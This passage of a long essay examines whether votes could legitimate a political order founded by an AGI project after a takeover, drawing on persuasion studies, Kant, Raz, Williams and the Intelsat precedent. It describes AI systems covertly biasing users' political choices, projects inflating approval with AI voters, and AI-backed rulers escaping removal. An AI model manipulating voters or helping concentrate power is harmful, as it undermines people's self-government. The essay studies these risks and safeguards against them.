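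In June 2026 a team from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, again led by Hackenburg, released the preprint *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The newer AI systems in the study out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

None of these experiments closely resembles version C. The participants were volunteers who could hear the other side as soon as they logged off, which in ordinary politics limits what any one persuader can achieve. Voters in version C would hear much less from the other side and would use the systems every day. Suppose one conversation a month moved a person by ten points, and two-fifths of the accumulated effect carried over from each month to the next. The total would approach 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the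 first, which may well be false, and no experiment has followed people for anything like five years.

The systems might change people's opinions without arguing at all. Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), asked people to complete political tasks with the help of a chatbot that secretly leaned left or right. Participants' decisions moved towards the chatbot's side, even if they belonged to the opposite party. This is closer to version C, where somebody may ask for help with a pension claim and come away with a better opinion of the pension system.

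An AI system can change someone's mind without manipulating them. If it truthfully tells a voter that infant deaths have halved, she has learned something relevant. The worry is that she cannot tell this from a false claim, and the British experiments suggest that a project training its systems only to persuade would probably also lead them to make more false claims.

### Changing who votes

An order can also raise its approval without changing anybody's mind by changing who votes. Suppose the country has ten million voters, of whom four million support the project. Each row of the table shows a different change to that electorate.

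| Change to the electorate | Yes votes | Total votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | 10 million | 40% |
| A new border leaves out a region of two million voters, 90 per cent of them opponents | 3.8 million | 8 million | 48% |
| Half the opponents emigrate | 4 million | 7 million | 57% |
| Three million settlers arrive, all supporters | 7 million | 13 million | 54% |
| The project gives the vote to 76 million AI systems, all supporters | 80 million | 86 million | 93% |

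Borders have decided the outcome of votes before. When the British Parliament partitioned Ireland in 1920, it gave Northern Ireland six of Ulster's nine counties, because unionist leaders feared that they could not securely control all nine. In 1973 nearly 99 per cent of those who voted there chose to stay in the United Kingdom. Most nationalists boycotted the vote, but they could not have won it, because the border had made them a minority.

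The United Nations planned a referendum for 1992 on whether Western Sahara should become independent or join Morocco, which controlled most of the territory. The vote has never been held, because Morocco and the independence movement could not agree on who counted as Sahrawi and could therefore vote. By 2000, UN officials had accepted about 86,000 of nearly 200,000 applicants.

AI voters would create a new problem. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could multiply far faster than people, so giving each of them a vote could quickly let whoever made the most copies decide elections. Some AI systems may one day have interests that deserve political representation. But if the project had designed 76 million voters to support it, their approval would clearly be a product of its own power. An observer who saw only the final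 result of 93 per cent would not know that most human voters had rejected the order.

### Telling independent approval from induced approval

In version C, comparing the vote with elections or surveys from before the takeover is less reliable than it sounds, since people may view the order more favourably simply because it now exists. Laurin concluded from her field studies that polls taken before a change overestimate later opposition, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*.

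An experiment would be better. Well before the referendum, an outside body could choose voters at random and give half of them news and advice independent of the project. Both groups would then vote by secret ballot, and their votes would be counted separately. If 93 per cent of the group without the independent news voted yes, but only 60 per cent of the group with it did, the project's information would probably account for about 33 points of its support. If 93 per cent of both groups voted yes, the project's news service would not explain the result.

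People would have to use the independent sources, though. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for getting around internet censorship. Access alone had almost no effect, because few of the students looked for foreign news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged them to read it, many kept reading afterwards, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed. A project in version C could therefore allow every foreign newspaper and still face little independent judgement.

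The outside body could also test Williams's idea about reflection by telling some voters how the systems had selected their news, including what was left out. The voters would need to hear this from someone other than the project and have time to talk it over with people they trusted. If most still approved, their approval would depend less on not knowing about the selection.

None of this would undo people's adaptation to an order that seems permanent. They would need to experience the alternative again. Stockholm did this on a small scale with a charge for driving into the city, which most residents had opposed. The city ran the charge from January to July 2006, switched it off, and held a referendum in September, when about 53 per cent voted to bring it back. Residents had recently lived with and without the charge, so resignation is a poor explanation for the result. In version C, the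 project could hand one service or one district back to human control for a year and then ask the people there which they preferred.

An outside body could guard against changes in the electorate by drawing up the list of voters as it stood on the day of the takeover, including people who had since left, and counting newcomers separately. France similarly limited the vote in New Caledonia's independence referendums of 2018 to 2021 to people with long-standing ties to the territory. Such a list becomes unfair over time because it leaves out people who have grown up or settled there since.

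Random assignment, disclosure and a separate count could show how far the project had shaped the votes in version C, though fear of collapse would still inflate approval. The project would also have to permit these checks, since it controls the systems that any outside body would have to work around. A refusal would not prove that the project had induced the approval, because it might have real security concerns, but observers would have no good way to tell.

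## What can approval still do when refusal is impossible?

Even if voters in version B have formed their opinions independently of the project, they can't refuse its rule, because a "no" would bring collapse. Their approval might still be useful for something other than consent, and several philosophers deny that a government's right to rule ever depended on a vote.

### Complaining to rulers who will stay

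People can complain to rulers whom they cannot remove. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant denied that subjects ever have a right to rebel but defended their right to criticise the government in print. He argued that a ruler who silences them deprives himself of knowledge he needs to correct his mistakes. Kant added that people who cannot speak openly form secret societies.

A referendum on the whole order provides little of this knowledge. The seven per cent who vote no in version B may object to the taxes, the police or the takeover itself, and many people with the same complaints will vote yes. Soviet ballots usually carried only one name, but some voters wrote complaints about housing or roads on them, which officials collected. The project would learn more from petitions or a list of specific questions, which people could answer without risking collapse. This assumes, as Kant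 did, that the rulers want to know people's complaints.

### Choosing the terms

The project could also let people decide questions other than whether it continues, such as who sits on its board or whether defendants get a jury. A vote on juries would be a real choice if the project would carry out either result and people could live with both.

Poland held a limited election of this kind in June 1989. The Communist Party and its allies reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the main chamber for themselves. But Solidarity, the opposition movement, won every seat open to it there, and voters crossed out enough names to defeat 33 of the 35 leading candidates on the government's unopposed list. By September a Solidarity adviser was prime minister. Voters in version B probably couldn't go that far, because Poland could keep its hospitals open without the Communist Party.

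Choosing office-holders does not show that the office should exist. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that procedures like Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, can legitimate how a company moderates speech but not the extent of its power over speech. Abiri means legitimacy in Weber's sense, but the point also applies to the right to rule. Elected board members could restrain the project without having authorised it, and the project would still decide which questions to ask.

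### Promising one another

Citizens can make promises to each other as well as to their rulers. Passengers in a lifeboat may promise to take turns bailing, and each then owes the others a turn, although none of them could have left the boat. Frank explains in *Against Normative Consent* that Estlund values promises to obey the law partly for a similar reason. People might obey anyway out of habit, but a promise assures others that they will obey even when they could get away with disobedience.

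People in version B could use this assurance. In a shortage, many would stick to their rations only if they expected their neighbours to do the same. A secret ballot provides little assurance, since nobody knows who promised, and someone who voted yes only to avoid collapse may cheat once it looks safe. An open pledge in each town would work better, if nobody were forced to sign. People would also be making the promise to their neighbours. If passengers promised each other to bail, their promise would not give a captain who had sunk the ship on purpose any right to command them.

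### Accepting the future without excusing the past

Chile's 1989 referendum approved rules for the country's future government without retroactively approving the coup that brought Pinochet to power. In 1984 Patricio Aylwin, an opponent of Pinochet, had proposed that the opposition treat Pinochet's constitution as a fact and set aside the question of its legitimacy. After Pinochet lost a 1988 plebiscite on extending his rule, the government and opposition agreed on 54 amendments, which about 91 per cent of voters approved in July 1989. Aylwin became president the next year and set up a commission to investigate the regime's killings and disappearances.

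The project could similarly hold one vote on its terms of government from year six and another on the founders' liability for the takeover. Nothing would collapse whichever way the second vote went. If people voted to keep their claims open, the project could not later say that the country had forgiven it, even with no court to act on the result. This may be the most useful thing a vote could do in version B.

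### Kant on obeying a successful revolution

Kant thought that people must obey the government that follows a revolution whether or not anyone has ratified it. In *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an English edition of his 1797 work, he argues that revolution is always wrong, but that once a new constitution is in place, its unlawful beginning does not release anyone from obeying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that people have a duty to live under common laws because only under such laws can they secure their freedom. A system of law also needs a final judge. If subjects could overrule the sovereign, somebody would have to settle disputes between the two, and that person would be the real sovereign.

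Obeying a new order does not erase the wrong done in imposing it. Kant held that a deposed monarch keeps his claim to the throne because the rebellion against him was unjust. He also warned against judging revolutions by their success. He remarked that if the revolutions that gave Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain their admired constitutions had failed, readers of their history would think that the now-celebrated founders had deserved execution.

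Kant would require the project's laws to be ones that a whole people could possibly agree to, which rules out a hereditary ruling class. A law that passes this test is just even if people would vote against it. Kant's example is a proportional war tax, which is not unjust merely because taxpayers think the war unnecessary. The project could not decide for people what would make them happy, since Kant considered a paternal government, even a kind one, the greatest despotism imaginable. This is a problem for rulers who justify their power mainly by how well their systems look after everyone. Nor could the project make its constitution permanent. Kant thought a people could not bind its descendants to a fixed religious creed, because that would stop them from correcting mistakes in it, and a constitution that an AGI enforced forever would do the same on a larger scale.

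Taylor argues in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought* that Kant supported enlightened absolute rule as part of a transition to democratic self-government that the monarch himself begins. On that reading, the project should be handing over power by year five. A referendum would add nothing to people's duty to obey it in the meantime.

Many readers have found this duty hard to accept. Maliks (2023) recounts that Ludwig Heinrich Jakob, who popularised Kant's philosophy, could not believe Kant meant it. In an earlier article, *Kant, the State, and Revolution*, Maliks defends a narrower duty, arguing that an extremely tyrannical regime does not qualify as a state. Citizens in version B would then have to judge for themselves whether the project governs by law or only by force, a decision Kant's argument about the final judge was supposed to spare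 them.

### Raz on authority as a service

Joseph Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following his instructions than by deciding for herself. He made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

The project could easily pass this test in some areas. A family that wants safe drinking water would do better to follow the project's rules about wells than to guess. But Raz thought that authority could vary by person and by subject. For example, a government's rules on drug safety would bind most people but might not bind an expert on medicines. So Version B would not give the project a general right to rule. The project could have authority over water supplies and none over religion or marriage, however good its advice about them was.

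A vote would not make the project's authority legitimate either. Raz thought consent to an authority generally binds people only if the authority already meets something like his test. Voters could still say whether the project's rules had helped them, and after five years they would be well placed to judge.

Stephen Darwall objects that a person may have good reason to follow an expert's instructions without the expert having any standing to demand obedience. A patient who ignores her doctor may be foolish, but she has not disobeyed anyone with a right to command her. If Darwall is right, the project's competence makes it a good adviser, but its claim to rule needs some other basis.

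### Williams on justifying power to each person

Williams held that a state must justify its power to everyone it rules, so the project would have to justify itself to the seven per cent as well as the majority. He thought the first question in politics is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. Rulers who secure these by terrorising some of their people have become part of the problem for those people.

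"We feed everyone" is a weak answer for the project to give a woman who lost her business in the takeover and who depends on the project for food only because it dismantled the old suppliers. She could reasonably ask why it still holds so much power, what protects her from it, and where she can go if it wrongs her again. Williams did not require every objector to be satisfied, and he thought that who had to be satisfied would depend on the circumstances. But her neighbours cannot accept a justification on her behalf, even if they make up 93 per cent of the voters. Their votes also count for less if the project's own power produced their acceptance.

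A vote in version B would do little to identify the people whom the project has failed to persuade.

### What people would have agreed to

Doctors give blood to an unconscious patient because she would agree if she could. Some philosophers similarly justify the state by arguing that rational people would have consented to it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, considers two objections. One is that hypothetical consent is no more use than hypothetical water is to a thirsty person. The other is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. The patient would agree because she wants to live, so her wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

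Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that patients could agree for many reasons, such as fear of death or wanting to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor may need to know only that this patient would agree, whatever her reason.

His answer to the first depends on why actual consent matters. Suppose one unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids transfusions, and another is merely terrified of needles. Neither would consent if awake. Giving blood to the Christian Scientist still seems worse, because her refusal would come from a commitment central to who she is, while the other patient may wish he were rid of his fear. Enoch calls this concern *nonalienation* and thinks imagined consent can sometimes satisfy it.

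The other concern is *sovereignty*, or who gets to decide. If Enoch's daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she does not threaten any of his deep commitments. But how much salt he eats is his decision, and what he would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant.

Enoch thinks politics is largely about sovereignty, so he calls accounts that base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". A dictatorship that suited everyone's deepest commitments would have something in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. The project might one day claim that its systems could predict what each citizen would accept on reflection more accurately than any ballot could. Even if this were true, the citizens would have no say. The referendum in version B hardly gives them one, because they cannot safely vote against the order. A binding vote on juries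 would give them a small say.

Estlund relies on what people ought to agree to. If someone needs a car to get to hospital, its owner may have a duty to lend it, and on Estlund's view the owner's refusal could make no moral difference. Frank replies that if people already have a duty to obey the state, their consent is superfluous, but if they have only a more general duty, such as to help keep others alive, they can choose how to fulfil it, and obeying that state is only one way.

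In Version B, only the project can keep food and medicine moving, which seems to remove the choice. But the duty this creates is to cooperate with the supply system, only as far as that system needs, and people have it whether or not they ought to consent to anything.

### Not making things worse

Suppose a hijacker has killed the pilots and is the only person on board who can fly the plane. The passengers owe it to one another not to attack him, but only as long as an attack would kill them all. The hijacker has no right to their obedience. If he orders them to sing, and silence would do no harm, they may stay silent. One of them may also quietly study the flight manual to learn to fly the plane.

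Citizens in version B may have a similar duty not to sabotage the power stations, and a nurse may have a duty not to walk out of her hospital. That doesn't mean she must inform on a neighbour who criticises the project or help pay for a monument to its founders. A right to rule, however, would normally include a right to tax her even for spending she disliked.

Kant would object that there is no law if everyone decides which orders matter. He has a point about traffic rules, which work only if people follow them without judging each case. The duty not to make things worse may therefore cover many ordinary laws. But people may still learn to run the hospitals themselves, and once they could do so safely, they would no longer owe each other this restraint.

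### The harm of a vote that nobody could lose

A vote can also give rulers authority they don't deserve. In July 1940, a month after Soviet troops occupied Estonia, the authorities held an election and struck out the opposition's candidates. The approved list won about 93 per cent, and the new parliament asked to join the Soviet Union. Soviet governments used the vote for decades to claim that Estonia had joined voluntarily, though the United States never recognised the annexation.

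Kant thought that a parliament whose members look to the government for jobs could disguise despotism by giving people the illusion of a right to oppose it. He also thought formally executing a king was worse than murdering him, because a trial presents the crime as law. Similarly, a founder who claims only to have won may do less damage than one who claims the people chose him.

Sham votes can make people distrust honest ones. In May 1945 Winston Churchill suggested a referendum on prolonging Parliament until Japan's defeat. Clement Attlee, the Labour leader, refused because referendums had too often been "the instrument of Nazism and Fascism". Britain did not hold a national referendum until 1975, though there were other reasons for the delay.

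They can also hide dissent, even from the rulers. In 1986 Romania's government held a referendum on cutting military spending, and officially nobody voted no. Three years later a revolution overthrew the country's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu. An honest count in version B could also mislead people. If half the voters are opponents and most of them vote yes out of fear, each opponent will see a 93 per cent yes vote and may conclude that almost everyone else is content. They would then find it harder to organise even a slow and bearable way out.

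Dissidents can sometimes use such a vote for their own purposes. In May 1989 East German activists watched the counting in local elections, found more votes against the official candidates than the government reported, and began regular protests about the fraud. They could do this only because they were able to watch the count. In version B, where the count is already honest, a single yes-or-no question on the whole order probably does more harm than good. Petitions, elections to the board and a separate question about the takeover could provide the same benefits without producing a figure that the project can misuse.

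### Withholding approval

If the project holds its referendum anyway, people may be able to withhold approval by abstaining rather than voting no. In November 1987 Poland's Communist government asked voters to approve economic and political reforms. About two-thirds of those who took part said yes, but the law required yes votes from a majority of everyone entitled to vote. Solidarity had called for a boycott, a third of the electorate stayed at home, and the government admitted defeat. Without a rule that counts abstentions against the proposal, officials can dismiss people who abstain as lazy or indifferent.

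A spoiled ballot is harder to dismiss than an abstention, because the voter turned up. In 2016 Hungary's government held a referendum to oppose European Union plans to resettle refugees. The government's side won 98 per cent of the valid votes, but about six per cent of those who took part spoiled their ballots, many at the urging of a satirical party. Fewer than half the electorate cast valid votes, so the result had no legal force.

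Signed protests are clearer still, because people can say exactly what they object to. They are also riskier, because the project would learn its critics' names. Representatives could object on their behalf. Kant allowed this even though he rejected rebellion. He thought that if a people's representatives never refused a government's demands, this was a sure sign that the people were corrupt and their representatives could be bought.

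The project could also add a third option to the ballot, for people who want its systems to keep running but do not accept its right to rule. Voters could choose it without risking collapse. If half of the 93 per cent did so, the project could keep supplying food and running hospitals, but it could not claim that most voters had approved its rule.

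## Could an AI-founded order be set up so that it can still be refused?

Founders who want rejection to stay feasible have to prepare for it long before anyone votes. The table compares six arrangements by the fallback each creates and by who would carry out a rejection.

| Arrangement | Fallback | Who carries out a "no" | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim rule with a fixed end | Whatever the founders agree will follow | The interim ruler | Nobody else is strong enough to remove the ruler |
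| Rule that lapses unless renewed | The old constitution, if it still works | The body that votes on renewal | The ruler controls that body, or people can't live without the systems |
| Old institutions kept staffed and funded | The old constitution in working order | The institutions' own staff | Skills fade, or the ruler stops paying |
| Control split among several holders | The same systems under different control | Any holder who withholds agreement | The holders collude, or one pulls far ahead |
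| Exit for regions or groups | Life outside the order | The people who leave | They still depend on the project's systems |
| Repeated votes | None beyond what already exists | Whoever would have carried out the first "no" | Dependence grows between votes, or "no" stops occurring to people |

### A fixed term

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends interim rule with a binding agreement to renegotiate. Its author thinks designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. However, the AI giving that help could belong to the project whose future is being negotiated.

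The paper's precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead of the other members in technology and controlled the organisation at first, but later accepted less power. Intelsat was not a founding, however, because governments joined it by treaty.

*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) sets out the 1964 terms. Members voted in proportion to their share of the costs, which gave the United States 61 per cent. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the treaty capped the newcomers' total at 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below about half. An American company, Comsat, managed the satellites. For the most important decisions, the United States needed 12.5 percentage points from other members.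 On some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the United States could then proceed without any European support.

In return, the members promised to negotiate permanent terms. Intelsat's committee had to report on the options by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members would try to have the new terms in force by January 1970. But under article XV the interim terms would continue until permanent ones replaced them, so if the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority.

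The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the shares. The United States could therefore have blocked it alone, but instead accepted a limit of 40 per cent on any one governor's votes. Comsat's management contract was to end after six years, and members could set up separate satellite systems if they consulted Intelsat first.

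Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the Americans agreed to this. In 1964 everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. European governments accepted poor terms because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The Americans promised to renegotiate in return for early control, but tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory and to agree on radio frequencies, which an international body allocated with one vote per country.

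Intelsat is good evidence that an interim ruler will give up power when it expects to need the others, but much weaker evidence about an AGI project whose lead might grow. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to share power, but points out that it currently depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for essential parts of the chip supply chain, a dependence it did not have with satellites. Other countries would therefore do best to insist on firm terms early, while they can still withhold something.

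They could also improve on Intelsat by changing what happens if talks fail. If the interim terms simply continue, the ruler gains from every delay. If all its powers end overnight, a country in version B faces collapse. A gradual change would avoid both problems. For example, the project's share of votes on its governing board could fall by ten points for each year without a permanent agreement, while its systems kept supplying food and medicine.

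### Rule that lapses

The German Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, but only until April 1937. The Reichstag renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The time limit did not restrain him, because by 1937 his government had banned every party but the Nazis and filled the Reichstag with its supporters. A renewal vote can protect people only if the ruler does not choose the voters or control what they know.

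Renewal also works badly if all the project's powers lapse together. Romer and Rosenthal's work on school budgets implies that the threat of losing everything helps whoever asks for renewal. The powers could instead lapse separately, so that citizens could take back one without putting the rest at risk. Citizens in version B cannot safely refuse to renew the project's management of the hospitals, but they could refuse to renew its power to write criminal law, as long as a human assembly was ready to take over.

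### Keeping the old institutions working

To keep the old constitution usable, the project would have to pay judges, engineers and nurses to go on working without its systems. The United States Naval Academy did something similar on a small scale. It had stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, but resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

Keeping a whole country in practice takes far more effort than teaching some officers an old skill. If the project's systems are better at medicine than human doctors, the regular unaided practice that Park and colleagues recommend would mean worse care for some patients so that everybody could keep the option of refusing the order. Practicing on simulators and routine cases could reduce this harm but probably not eliminate it.

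The old institutions would also need money that the project could not cut off, perhaps from a fund held abroad, and their own copies of land titles, medical records and court files. Otherwise, they could take over only if the project let them. Even well-funded courts could not force out a project that had machines to fight for it.

### Leaving

An order might let people refuse it by leaving, rather than by voting to end it. Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, as the Republic of China did in 1976. Leaving a political order is harder. Klosko examined several reforms that would give citizens a real choice between consenting and refusing. He argued that the choice is fair only if the state does not make refusers worse off than they were before it intervened. He calls that earlier position the baseline and, for an ordinary state, takes it to be life without any government.

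Michael Walzer suggested that people who refuse could stay as "resident aliens at home", without a vote and exempt from most military service. Klosko thinks many people would gladly accept this, since many don't vote anyway. Refusers would still benefit from courts and national defence, and Walzer thought they should obey the law and help defend the country. Klosko argues that if they owe this much after explicitly refusing, their obligations must come from something other than consent.

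A state could put more pressure on refusers by denying them public services, but then it would owe them lower taxes and would have to let them arrange their own schools and clinics. It could even deny them police protection. Klosko thinks almost everyone would consent rather than lose it. But those who still refused would be entitled to protect themselves, and no government can let private groups use force as they see fit. He concludes that none of these reforms can make consent the basis of political obligation.

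He is more sympathetic to letting a region secede, an option defended by the philosopher Harry Beran. Secession works only where the objectors live close together, form a local majority and would accept the new government. A special territory for dissenters seems to him no better than making them leave the country.

People in the test case lived under the old constitution five years earlier, so the project could offer refusers a real baseline if it kept that constitution usable. Klosko, by contrast, has to imagine life without government. But his problem about self-defence would be worse here, because a region that left might want advanced AI to protect itself from the project, and the project might see this as an intolerable danger.

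### Asking again

Fourteen American states ask voters at regular intervals whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. The interval is twenty years in eight states, ten in five and sixteen in Michigan, according to J. H. Snider's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* (2026). Snider traces the twenty-year interval to Thomas Jefferson's belief that each generation should be able to rewrite its constitution. The question goes on the ballot automatically, so the legislature cannot avoid it.

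If Michigan voters reject a state constitutional convention, the existing constitution stays in effect, according to CBS News' *Michigan Proposal 1 asks whether voters want a state constitutional convention* (2026). If they approve one, they elect delegates to draft changes and then vote on whether to accept those changes. Voting yes therefore commits them only to holding a convention.

Even so, voters seldom approve a convention. Rhode Island's voters called the most recent convention of this kind in 1984. In November 2026 Michigan's voters rejected one for the fourth time since the state adopted its present constitution in 1963. With 16 per cent of the votes counted, 75.6 per cent were against, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026). In 2010, 66.6 per cent voted against one, according to The Arab American News'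 *Two statewide proposals head to Michigan’s November ballot* (2026).

Snider blames legislators, who want to keep control over amendments, and interest groups that have invested in influencing the legislature. In Alaska in 2022, opponents of a convention outspent supporters by almost 80 to 1. In Maryland, Snider says, the legislature used vague wording about the required majority to make success nearly impossible. In 2010 most Maryland voters who answered the question said yes, but the proposal failed because the total included voters who left it blank.

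Snider campaigns for more conventions, and many of the defeats could be explained more simply by voters being content with their constitutions. Opponents of a convention in Michigan argued that the constitution had adapted well enough and did not need replacing. Voters there can also propose amendments by petition, so they don't need a convention to change what they dislike. The results are therefore compatible with both contentment and an unfair campaign.

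The automatic question is the useful part of this system for the project because it would stop the founders from choosing a favorable moment for the vote. But voters seldom reopen a settled order even when they can do so safely, and in the test case a "yes" leaves things as they are. A series of large majorities for the project might partly reflect this caution.

Repeated votes also don't stop the country from becoming more dependent on the project between votes. Before each vote, independent inspectors could check whether hospitals, courts and food supplies would still work without the project. If not, the project would have to repair the fallback before claiming any mandate from the result.

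### Who would make an interim ruler leave?

Military rulers have often promised to be temporary. General Zia-ul-Haq took power in Pakistan in July 1977 and promised elections within ninety days, but he was still in power when he died in 1988. Portugal's officers overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974, promised elections within a year, and held them on the first anniversary of the coup. Jerry Rawlings handed power in Ghana to an elected president in September 1979, a few months after seizing it, and took it back at the end of 1981.

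All of these rulers depended on soldiers who could change sides and on an economy that other people ran, but an AGI project might depend on neither. Forethought says such a project could return power by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders, but that doing so "would be the project's choice". Its Intelsat study leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive advantage.

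Assis, an independent researcher, proposes a technical limit on emergency power. The person in charge would hold a cryptographic key that expired after 72 hours and could not renew itself. This could work only if every important system checked the key and the ruler could not replace those systems. Assis admits that nobody could set up the scheme today, partly because its rules would restrict the organisations most capable of building it.

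AI systems might also refuse to help a ruler who stayed too long. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic instructs them to refuse, as soldiers and officials sometimes have, to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. The models are to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether that power can be held to account, and whether its holder is acting openly. OpenAI commits in its Model Spec not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode civic participation.

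These rules could make an unlawful takeover harder, but they are a weak way to enforce an end date. Anthropic wants its models to refuse to help, but not to resist through deception or sabotage, so a ruler they refused could turn to other systems. Anthropic's constitution covers the models it offers for general use, and specialised models may follow different rules. Most importantly, developers can rewrite these rules, so if the project is itself the developer, the people the rules are supposed to restrain could change them.

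A public end date would at least make the rules easier to apply. An AI system may struggle to judge whether an emergency justifies a new police power, but it can easily tell that a ruler's term has ended. It would then need to know which work to stop. In version B, refusing all work would cause the collapse everybody fears, so the systems would have to keep the hospitals running, refuse to arrest the ruler's opponents, and take instructions from the successor named in the agreement.

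Founders could go further and build the end date into the systems' goals. MacAskill imagines an AGI that enforces a constitution forever, and a similar system could enforce a ruler's departure. For this to work, the ruler would have to lose the ability to retrain the systems, and others would have to be able to confirm that loss. The method is risky because systems that nobody can retrain would carry out a badly written agreement as reliably as a good one.

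### Would a working alternative be dangerous?

A rival government with its own advanced AI could start a race in which each side neglects safety to stay ahead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a single international project with a legal or practical monopoly on building AGI, partly to leave time for safety work. The project is also meant to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

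Most of the fallback in the test case would not threaten such a monopoly, because nurses, judges, farmers and power station engineers who can work without the project's systems are not a rival AGI programme. A monopoly on building the most dangerous technology is also different from a monopoly on government. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections, but they still make their own laws.

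The objection has more force against whoever would enforce a refusal. Removing the project against its will would take comparable power, and anyone with that much power would be the kind of rival the monopoly is meant to prevent.

The prospect of permanent rule can also provoke a race. Forethought warns that countries outside an AGI project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it because they fear living under a world government. It recommends giving them a large share of the benefits and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty. An end date would help reassure them if they believed in it, but it would be hard to convince them without some means of enforcement.

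Splitting control of a single project among several governments may be the best compromise. Each government would hold part of what the project needs to operate its most powerful systems, so none could use them alone, and there would be no second project to race against. The governments could then check one another, but their citizens could refuse the order only if they could replace those governments. The governments could also collude, or one could secretly copy the systems.

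Shared control is slow as well. Under Intelsat's rules, the threshold for some decisions fell after sixty days without agreement, which would be far too long if an AI system were already causing harm. The partners could let any one of them order a pause but require several to agree before the project used its systems against people.

When its term ended, the project might still say that a handover was too dangerous. This could be true, because the old institutions might have no experience controlling such systems. But if the project decides when a handover is safe, it has a reason to keep finding it unsafe. The partners could instead give that decision to an outside body and limit each extension to a few months, during which the project would have to train its successors.
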